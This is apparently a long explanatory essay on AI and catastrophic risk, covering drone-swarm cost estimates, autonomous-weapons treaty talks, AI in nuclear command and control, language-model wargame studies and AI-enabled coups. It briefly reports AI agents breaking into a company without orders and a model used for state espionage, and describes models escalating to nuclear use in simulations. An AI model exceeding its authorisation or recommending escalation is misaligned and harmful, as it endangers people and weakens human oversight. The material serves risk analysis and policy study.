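A large military could easily find $400 million, but $3.2 trillion is more than the roughly $2.7 trillion that all the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. On these figures, cost might not prevent a swarm from killing a million people, but it would very probably prevent one from killing everybody.

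### Testing the assumptions

Aguirre's $100 is a forecast for mass production. Turchin found small camera drones on sale for $30 in 2018, but they carried no weapon and could not recognise a person. The small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine usually cost several hundred dollars. They also fail more often than Aguirre assumes. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones did not reach their targets. At $500 a drone and a 30 per cent success rate, the formula gives about $3,300 a death, or $3.3 billion for a million deaths. That is eight times Aguirre's figure, but a major power could still afford it.

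Range is a more serious problem. Turchin notes that a small drone's battery lasts about ten minutes, which limits it to one or two kilometres. A drone that can fly 1.5 kilometres covers a circle of about 7 square kilometres, so an attacker would need at least 140 launch points to cover a city of 1,000 square kilometres. Turchin expects small combustion engines could extend the range to about 1,000 kilometres, but the engine he cites cost $345, more than three times the price of Aguirre's entire drone. Mass production would lower that price, but a very cheap drone that can fly very far remains much harder to build than one that is only cheap.

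Delivery also gets harder as the attack grows. Two large freight aircraft could lift the 200 tonnes of drones in the second row, not counting packaging and launch equipment. Turchin thinks only large cargo ships could carry a billion drones, and those ships would have to unload near every populated part of the world without anyone stopping them. Doubling the price of the drones may be a fair allowance for an attack on one nearby city, but it is almost certainly too little for a worldwide attack, since the last villages are the most expensive to reach.

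Turchin is pessimistic about defences because lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight, jammers have a short range, and a swarm could attack a net repeatedly until it tears. He assumes that it would take hundreds of drones to kill each person in a bunker, warship or defended base. Even if millions of people were in such places, he estimates that killing them would take about a billion drones, a small fraction of the number needed for everyone else. Most civilians would have only their homes for protection, and he thinks they could not hold out there for more than a few days.

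But an attacker's drones also have to outlast people who hide. A drone with a ten-minute battery cannot wait for a family to leave its cellar, so Turchin adds a requirement that the drones operate independently for days or even years, in bad weather, perhaps by recharging from sunlight. Nobody has shown that a weapon costing anywhere near $100 can do this.

Jamming is a less dependable defence than drone losses in Ukraine might suggest, because it works by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, which an autonomous drone doesn't need. Turchin expected better jamming to push armies towards autonomy for this reason.

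The calculation for eight billion deaths also assumes perfect coordination. To kill everyone with 16 billion drones, half of which fail, the swarm must send a new drone after each failure and never waste one on somebody already dead. If the attacker cannot check the results and sends two drones at each person, a quarter of humanity, or 2 billion people, survives. The attacker would need 33 drones per person, about 264 billion in all, to bring the expected number of survivors below one.

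Even this number holds only if drones can reach everybody. If one person in 10,000 were out of reach, 800,000 people would survive. Turchin lists remote islands and submarines among the places where people might survive, although they would have to rebuild civilisation from very little. He also accepts that humanity could survive a swarm attack that killed nine people in ten. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover.

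### Cheaper weapons and the number of drones

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. An attack that killed everyone in one large city would not meet this definition. They conclude that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future.

Maas and colleagues doubt this partly because states already have weapons that kill more cheaply. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, and its share of a $42 million bomber that carries 20 of them adds roughly $2 million. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, the cost would be about $70 a death, compared with Aguirre's $400. They also cite a 1969 UN study in which biological weapons were hundreds of times cheaper than nuclear ones, but warn that its figures are badly out of date.

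This comparison is most persuasive for states that have already paid to develop nuclear weapons. A government without them would have to build reactors or enrichment plants and obtain fissile material, while drone parts are on sale almost everywhere. Estimates of the cost of a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, about the price of Aguirre's swarm. Drones also leave buildings standing and could target particular people, which might appeal to a government that wants to take a city intact or use force against part of its own population.

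Maas and colleagues also doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was larger, at about five million drones in 2020. Maas and colleagues conceded that a globally catastrophic attack could become possible if all commercial production switched to weapons, and that governments might expand production quickly if they expected a war between major powers.

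The war in Ukraine produced such an expansion. In a November 2025 interview with Reuters, US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll estimated that Ukraine and Russia were each making about 4 million drones a year, and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year but planned to buy at least a million within two to three years. Driscoll was arguing for larger purchases, so he had a reason to emphasize other countries' capacity. Many of the drones are cheap short-range models that the Janes forecast may not have included. Even so, if he is roughly right, either Ukraine or Russia could make the 2 million drones in Aguirre's million-death attack in six months.

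The same war gives a reason to doubt that two drones are enough for each death. At that rate, 8 million drones a year would kill 4 million people, but most estimates put soldiers killed on both sides since 2022 in the hundreds of thousands. If 200,000 people died in one year, all killed by drones, each death would have taken 40 drones, or $20,000 at $500 apiece. A million deaths would then take 40 million drones and $20 billion, not counting delivery. Eight billion deaths would take 320 billion drones and $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

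Forty drones per death is probably too high for an attack on civilians. Many drones in Ukraine carry only cameras or are used against vehicles, and soldiers take cover and jam the drones' signals. People in an undefended city would be easier targets, so the true number is probably between 2 and 40. At either end of that range, a large military could afford enough drones to kill a million people, but nobody could afford enough to kill eight billion.

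Maas and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, though no longer because of the size of the drone market. Most drones in Ukraine still have pilots, and armies use them up at the front instead of storing them. But converting a piloted drone may take little more than better software and a better chip, so the shortage of autonomous drones could end quickly. The more durable obstacles to a global catastrophe are the short range of cheap drones, the difficulty of delivering them to several regions at once, and the lack of any obvious reason for a government to launch such an attack.

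Terrorists have fewer factories and less chance of hiding such preparations, so Maas and colleagues think they could not scale an attack up to a global level. They see more danger in attacks that need few drones. Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have suggested that swarms could spread chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Drones might also hit nuclear power plants, shipping canals or other places that much of the world depends on. In these cases the damage would come mainly from disease, radiation or a broken supply line, and the attacker might not need autonomous weapons to cause it.

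### Turchin's conditions

Turchin accepts most objections to the swarm scenario and treats them as conditions it would have to meet. Drones would have to cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1. They would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with help from larger carrier drones, and they would have to get past defences. General AI would have to arrive several years after the narrow AI that lets a small drone find its target; otherwise superintelligence would probably become the greater danger first. Governments would also have to build huge swarms and turn them on civilians, which he considers plausible only in something like a world war, a new cold war or a world full of failed states.

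He bases his price limit on the roughly $100 billion he thinks a superpower might spend on one weapon. With one drone for each of 10 billion people, that budget allows $10 a drone if every drone works. He estimates that a thousandfold increase in production would make drones seven times cheaper, or about 18 per cent cheaper with each doubling. That would reduce a starting price of just under $10 to about $1.30.

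The estimate depends on demand that never appeared. Turchin used a projection of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, while Maas and colleagues report about five million in 2020. He also thought the 2020s could bring tens of billions of small military drones. Production grew enormously during the war in Ukraine, but by late 2025 the largest producers were making millions a year, thousands of times fewer than he thought possible.

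Turchin puts the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at about 1 per cent and describes it as possible but unlikely. He doesn't derive this figure from his conditions, but requiring several conditions to hold together can produce a number this small. For example, five independent conditions with a 40 per cent chance each would all hold about 1 per cent of the time. Turchin's conditions are not independent, however, because a world war would also increase production, lower prices and give governments a reason to use the swarms.

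Turchin's path to extinction also includes an accidental command that sends a large stockpile against all humans, which no commander would want. The stockpile could grow that large without any accident. He points out that the Soviet Union built about 100 times as many nuclear weapons as it needed to do unacceptable damage to the United States, because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike and missile defences. Rival drone powers could reason the same way and each build far more drones than any sensible plan required.

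Turchin thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. In a world war, nuclear weapons could destroy cities and bunkers, engineered diseases could reach remote places, and drones could kill people who had escaped both. Autonomous weapons might also make such a war more likely. *Position*, a 2024 paper on autonomous weapons, argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. If a war that started this way turned nuclear, swarms would have been a risk factor for existential catastrophe even though they could not cause one alone.

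### Treaty talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) records campaigners' frustration that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) then gave a group of experts ten days a year to discuss the weapons but no mandate to negotiate. The group nonetheless produced a draft.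 According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states were ready by September 2026 to negotiate from this draft.

The ICRC supports the draft's two-tier approach. Governments would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. The ban would cover the drones in Aguirre's calculation because they target people, and the limits on scale would also be relevant to a mass attack. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread. The precedent is encouraging, but armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they have for drones.

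The convention's members held their review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with an agreement to work out an instrument within two years, but members did not decide whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition, and activists told the Los Angeles Times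 that the United States had also blocked stronger language.

Even a binding treaty would have to define human control. In his interview with Ford, Bostrom doubted that a person adds real oversight by just pressing a button when the computer recommends firing. He is probably right that such a person would catch few mistakes. He thought it more important that somebody be accountable when things go wrong, and he was not sure exactly what a treaty should ban.

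Requiring a person to press a button to approve each strike would still have some value against a mass attack, because the attack would again need many people, as it would without a swarm. If each approval took ten seconds, one person would need about 230 days without a break to approve 2 million strikes. A thousand people could do it in under six hours, but the commander would have to find a thousand people willing to take part, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody. Accountability after the attack offers less protection when the person responsible is a head of government who expects to win.

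Verification would also be difficult, because a factory that makes piloted drones can make autonomous ones and inspectors could not easily tell them apart. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for charitable donors, does not consider a ban the most tractable remedy. It recommends research on how these weapons affect the risk of war between great powers, and measures to build confidence between the states most likely to use them, perhaps starting with talks between two governments. Such talks would avoid the convention's consensus rule, but they would still need the cooperation of governments like those activists blamed for the result in Geneva.

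## AI in decisions about nuclear weapons

A drone swarm would need an enormous number of weapons to cause a global catastrophe. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, and the largest arsenals could easily cause such a catastrophe. An AI system could therefore contribute to one by misreading a sensor once, even without superintelligence or a harmful goal. For this reason, Maas and colleagues see much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons than in swarms.

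AI can affect nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state orders, carries out or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. It can also affect things outside this system, such as the power supply, the news that leaders read and an adversary's ability to find hidden missiles.

### Six routes to escalation

Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which AI could lead to nuclear war, using terms from the political scientist James Johnson. Escalation is intentional when a state knowingly raises the stakes for strategic gain, for example with a first strike. It is inadvertent when leaders act on wrong information, and accidental when human and machine failures lead to a launch that nobody properly decided on. Johnson calls escalation catalytic when a third party provokes a war between two others.

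The last column of the table applies the two questions about wanting and obedience, which the chapter does not use.

| Route | Type of escalation | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Accidental | Control failure |
| Less time to decide | Inadvertent or accidental | Structural |
| Failures in peripheral systems | Accidental or inadvertent | Control failure or honest mistake |
| Corrupted information | Inadvertent, or provoked by a third party | Misuse |
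| Cyberattack on command systems | Intentional, inadvertent or provoked by a third party | Misuse, or a control failure if an AI agent attacks without orders |
| Weaker strategic stability | Intentional, inadvertent or accidental | Structural, though a deliberate first strike is also misuse |

**Automated decisions.** A state could let an AI system authorise a launch, or let it choose the targets after a person has ordered one. A launch in circumstances where the government did not want one would be a control failure. Few states seem interested in automating these decisions. Some American commentators have called for an automatic retaliation system, but senior defence officials have insisted on keeping a person in the decision, and Maas and colleagues found no sign that China was working towards automated launch. Such a system would also be hard to train, because developers have few reliable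 images of targets such as mobile missile launchers.

AI could leave leaders less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. If AI lets one side act faster, the other has less time to find out what is happening. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation. Each side speeds up because the other does, even though neither wants rushed decisions. A government that overestimates its rival's AI will hurry just as much as if its estimate were correct.

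**Failures in peripheral systems.** Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid prevents a wider blackout by disconnecting a region that contains an early-warning radar. Officers who lose the radar during a crisis might mistake the outage for the start of an attack. The disconnection is a control failure if the grid company had wanted the radar to keep its power, and an honest mistake if nobody at the company knew the radar was there. In either case, the people responsible for nuclear safety may never have heard of the software.

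**Corrupted information.** A terrorist group could fabricate a video of a president announcing a strike, hoping that a rival state will respond. Less ambitious propaganda could also mislead leaders during a crisis or make it harder for them to back down. Better control over AI would do little to prevent this, because the system is already doing what the forger intends.

**Cyberattack on command systems.** A state might attack its enemy's nuclear command system to prevent retaliation, but an intrusion meant only to read messages could also cause a war. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so it could mistake an intrusion aimed at its conventional forces for an attempt to disarm it. Britain is less likely to make this mistake because its nuclear command system supports no conventional operations. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states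 were systematically using AI for cyberattacks. Since then, Anthropic has attributed the espionage campaign that used Claude to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and OpenAI's agents have broken into a company without orders.

**Weaker strategic stability.** Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Submarines provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find, and cheap autonomous naval drones might find them. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its rival can follow each one with probability *t*, independently of the others. The chance of following all ten is

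*t*¹⁰.

This is 0.1 per cent if *t* is one half, but 60 per cent if *t* is 0.95. The rival would still have to destroy all ten at almost the same moment, and a single survivor could devastate many cities. However, a government that feared for its submarines might decide to use its weapons before it lost them, even if the rival had sent its drones only to watch.

Only automated launch lets a machine make the decision. In the other five routes, people still decide, but they may have bad information or too little time. A promise that humans will make the final decision therefore does little to reduce most of the danger.

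### Perimeter and the Petrov alarm

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which it deployed late in the Cold War. Officers would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved. Perimeter used conventional automation and had nothing like a modern language model in it.

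Perimeter arguably made war less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack has a strong reason to launch on the first warning. If he trusts a machine to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. The system would then reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation but add some risk of accidental escalation.

How serious that drawback is depends on whether the conditions for launch could all be met by mistake. One event could satisfy several of them, so they may not work as separate safeguards. For example, a heavy conventional attack on Moscow during a crisis could cause explosions and cut communications at the same time. The human operators would then be the only remaining safeguard.

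The most famous example of a human safeguard is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellite system indicated that one American missile had been launched, and then four more. Relations with the United States were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

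Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had reported it as genuine, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

A war that began this way would have been inadvertent, caused by a faulty sensor rather than a machine pursuing its own goal. Petrov's understanding of how an enemy would behave helped prevent it, and the satellite system did not take such behavior into account. A modern AI system could take much more into account, but no developer can train or test it on real examples of a nuclear first strike. Garcia points out that systems that learn from data can produce unpredictable results in situations their training did not cover.

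### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative. Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

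99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. A government that launched at every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 27 years.

Now suppose an officer checks each alarm against a separate source, such as ground radar. The check confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. The officer then confirms a false alarm about once every 2,700 years, and about half of confirmed alarms are real. The check is valuable because its errors are independent of the system's.

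Trust in automation can cancel most of this benefit. The table shows what happens if the officer sometimes accepts the system's verdict without looking at the second source.

| Share of alarms accepted without a check | Average time between false alarms that get through | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 years | 50% |
| 10% | 250 years | 8% |
| 50% | 54 years | 2% |
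| All | 27 years | 1% |

An officer who skips the check only one time in ten loses about nine tenths of the protection. The risk is realistic. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system had classified them as enemy missiles. Using a single AI system to process both satellite and radar data causes the same loss of protection, because one fault could then produce both the alarm and its confirmation.

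If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 on a given day, an alarm from the same system is real about 91 per cent of the time. False alarms are no more frequent than before, but a sensible officer would now believe them. The number of missiles justified Petrov's scepticism much better than the political situation did.

AI could also make warning systems safer. If better software reduced false alarms to one day in a million, about half of all alarms would be real, even before anyone checked them. But no trial could last long enough to confirm that rate, which amounts to one false alarm every 2,700 years, so engineers would have to rely on simulated attacks.

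### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are more likely to use language models as advisers than to give them launch authority. Several researchers have therefore tested what the models recommend in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, by giving them control of imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

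These models are several generations old, and a later experiment showed that the prompt and settings can greatly change the results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for a nuclear attack. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's answers less random reduced the score by 48 per cent.

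Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that instructions can change how much a model escalates. But even with the better instructions, escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly, and the study covered only one model. If fewer than 50 words of instruction can reduce escalation so much, equally short instructions from an anxious general could presumably increase it.

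In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland.

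No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks also rarely made the other side retreat. Payne could observe the response to 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, where running out of time meant defeat. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look far safer than it was.

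All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. In one case, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the rule turned them into an all-out attack. This was accidental escalation, one of the six routes, though it followed a deliberate choice to use nuclear weapons.

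The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game immediately. A real leader who gained territory with nuclear weapons would still face dead citizens, lost allies and fallout. The models may have escalated because it was a good way to play the game, not because they would recommend nuclear war to a government. But the rules did not force them to escalate. In a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

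Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent.

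GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models cannot explain the whole gap between under 2 per cent and 95 per cent. Part of it is arithmetic. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, which makes roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

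A rate that looks reassuring for one piece of advice would thus lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games. The rules and each side's responses to the other probably explain the rest of the gap.

The answers were also unstable. All five repetitions agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

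A model can be consistent and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

The experiments show that a model's advice on nuclear weapons can depend on a deadline, a short instruction or chance, so an official who gets one restrained answer has learned little about what the model would recommend in the next crisis. The experiments cannot predict what a government would do with AI advice. Officials would also have other evidence and might ignore the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and their fixed options left out steps such as asking for more information or consulting allies.

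### Would a nuclear war be existential?

A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. American planners estimated in 1962 that an attack with the whole US arsenal would kill 285 million people in the target countries. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US war plans, later recalled a projection of up to 600 million deaths worldwide, about a fifth of humanity at the time. Neither figure included deaths from the war's effect on the climate.

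In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues popularised the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail far from any explosion. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that a war with only 100 bombs could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40 per cent for five years, and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger.

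Critics dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional war in more detail and found no lasting effect on the global climate. Robock's group replied that the simulation assumed too little fuel for a dense city.

Estimates can differ greatly because each is the product of four uncertain quantities: how much fuel the target areas contain, what share of it burns, how much soot each tonne produces, and what share of the soot rises high enough. If a critic halves all four, the total falls to a sixteenth. The 150 million tonnes of soot in the worst scenario for a US–Russian war would become about 9 million, which is still more than the 5 million that Robock's group had assumed for 100 small bombs. Moderately lower assumptions therefore rule out the worst outcome but still lead to a famine. To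 rule out serious cooling, at least one of the quantities would have to be far lower, as the Los Alamos group believes is the case for the share of soot that rises high enough.

Even the worst of these estimates falls well short of extinction. If five billion people died, about three billion would survive, as many as were alive in 1960. In the simulations, countries such as Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity is expected to survive even a collapse that killed more than 99.99 per cent of people.

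Even if some people survived, they might never recover. They would inherit books, tools and scrap metal that our ancestors did not have. But miners have already used up much of the coal and ore that was easy to reach, and the survivors might fight over what was left. Small groups could also die out gradually, or rebuild a much worse society. No historical collapse comes close to this scale, so confidence in either recovery or permanent decline is hard to justify.

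In a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer and colleagues examined whether AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or geoengineering, in this case by deliberately overheating the planet. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no such scenario could be described. They found that nuclear weapons were very unlikely to cause extinction, even if AI used the whole world's arsenal, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The attack would also probably produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

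The other two methods worried the researchers more. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone would still leave isolated groups, but the researchers could not rule out that something would then kill the survivors. Factories could also, in principle, produce enough of certain extremely powerful greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable. Both would take a great deal of time and effort, and people would be trying to stop them.

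Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, access to the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. A faulty warning system might have some access to nuclear forces, but it has none of the other three. These conditions concern deliberate extermination, so they do not show that an accidental nuclear war would be harmless. Evidence about the harm from such a war comes from estimates of its physical effects, and it is weaker on whether humanity would recover than on whether it would survive.

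### Risk factor or direct cause

An AI system would be a direct cause of nuclear war if it launched weapons without a human decision. Perimeter would have been such a system if it had run without human operators. If AI leads a person to give the order, through a false alarm, a forged video or fear for the country's submarines, it has made war more likely, but the war also required missiles ready to launch, a hostile relationship and a leader prepared to act.

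Narrow AI that makes nuclear war more likely is usually only a risk factor for existential catastrophe. It would be a direct cause only if the war by itself ended humanity's prospects, or if an AI system then attacked the survivors or stopped them from rebuilding. The second possibility requires a system close to the one described in RAND's four conditions.

A risk factor can still justify a great deal of effort. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is one in 1,000 each year and AI raises it by half. Suppose also that such a war would kill a billion people and that one in 100 such wars would lead to an existential catastrophe. AI would then add an expected 500,000 deaths a year and a one-in-200,000 annual chance of existential catastrophe. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI changes the risk of nuclear war, so the example shows only that the expected deaths could be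 reason enough to act, whatever the risk of extinction.

### What states have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time their countries had said this together. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

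The Lima statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States had promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning systems and intelligence, where most of the six routes begin. The United States put similar wording in its first draft of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before other states joined that November.

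Governments have agreed on less since Lima. Shortly before that meeting, the UN resolution on military AI that Garcia describes had won 165 votes to two, but it created no binding rules. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. The two countries could return to the subject in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026.

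An officer who approves every alarm satisfies the Lima wording just as well as one who rejects a false alarm, as Petrov did. For high-risk uses, such as those close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system. States would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect their warning centres, but each could run its own tests. Examiners could insert unannounced false alarms into exercises and count how many the officers rejected.

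## Seizing power with an AI-run military

A small group could use AI-run armed forces to try to set up a regime that nobody could ever remove. Such a regime might kill far fewer people than drone swarms or nuclear war and still be an existential catastrophe, because the loss would be permanent. Even in the worst estimates for swarms and nuclear war, some people survive and might rebuild. Although such a takeover would be misuse, most safeguards against misuse would do little to prevent it.

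### Two meanings of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, argues in *Two different meanings of "misuse"* that the word covers two threats with different remedies. The first is weak actors gaining the ability to do great damage, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon. The second is powerful actors using AI to entrench themselves. A head of government, for example, might abolish elections and keep every opponent under surveillance. The AI system's lawful owners have often authorised this second kind of misuse.

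Refusals and access limits work against weak actors such as terrorists because these actors depend on a company's model, and the company can refuse them. A government that owns its system can have engineers train the refusals out of the model and can decide for itself who is authorised to use it. Better protection against theft does not help either, since the government has no need to steal the system.

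Refusals can still hinder an insider. If the head of an AI company wanted its models to help him take over a country, and the ordinary models refused, he would need a version without safeguards. The company could require several people to approve access to that version, so he would have to persuade or bypass them. Measures like this work by making more people aware of what an insider is doing. They are much weaker against a head of government who can order the company to hand over the model.

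Limiting access can also make entrenchment easier. If only a few organisations can use the most capable models, fewer people can misuse them for terrorism, but those organisations gain an advantage over everyone else.

### Why coups need soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, either by overthrowing a government or by removing the legal limits on an office its leader already holds. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* and first asked how people stage a coup without AI. The question matters because every ruler so far has needed other people to fight, govern and produce goods, and those people can refuse.

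In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service, so they formally commanded almost every armed force in the country. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. But Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect him.

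To remove Yeltsin, the plotters needed commanders to pass on an order to attack and troops to carry it out against the crowd. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin on the first day. By most accounts, officers of an elite KGB unit then refused to storm the building, and several senior commanders held their forces back. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the coup collapsed within three days of its announcement.

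Suppose a coup needs ten units and each obeys with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the ten units, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. Real units do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so they watch one another. A few early refusals or successes can therefore determine whether the whole coup succeeds.

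Soldiers' consciences are an unreliable safeguard. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and brought in other units, and in early June the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. His refusal delayed the crackdown, but the government needed only enough willing generals to carry it out.

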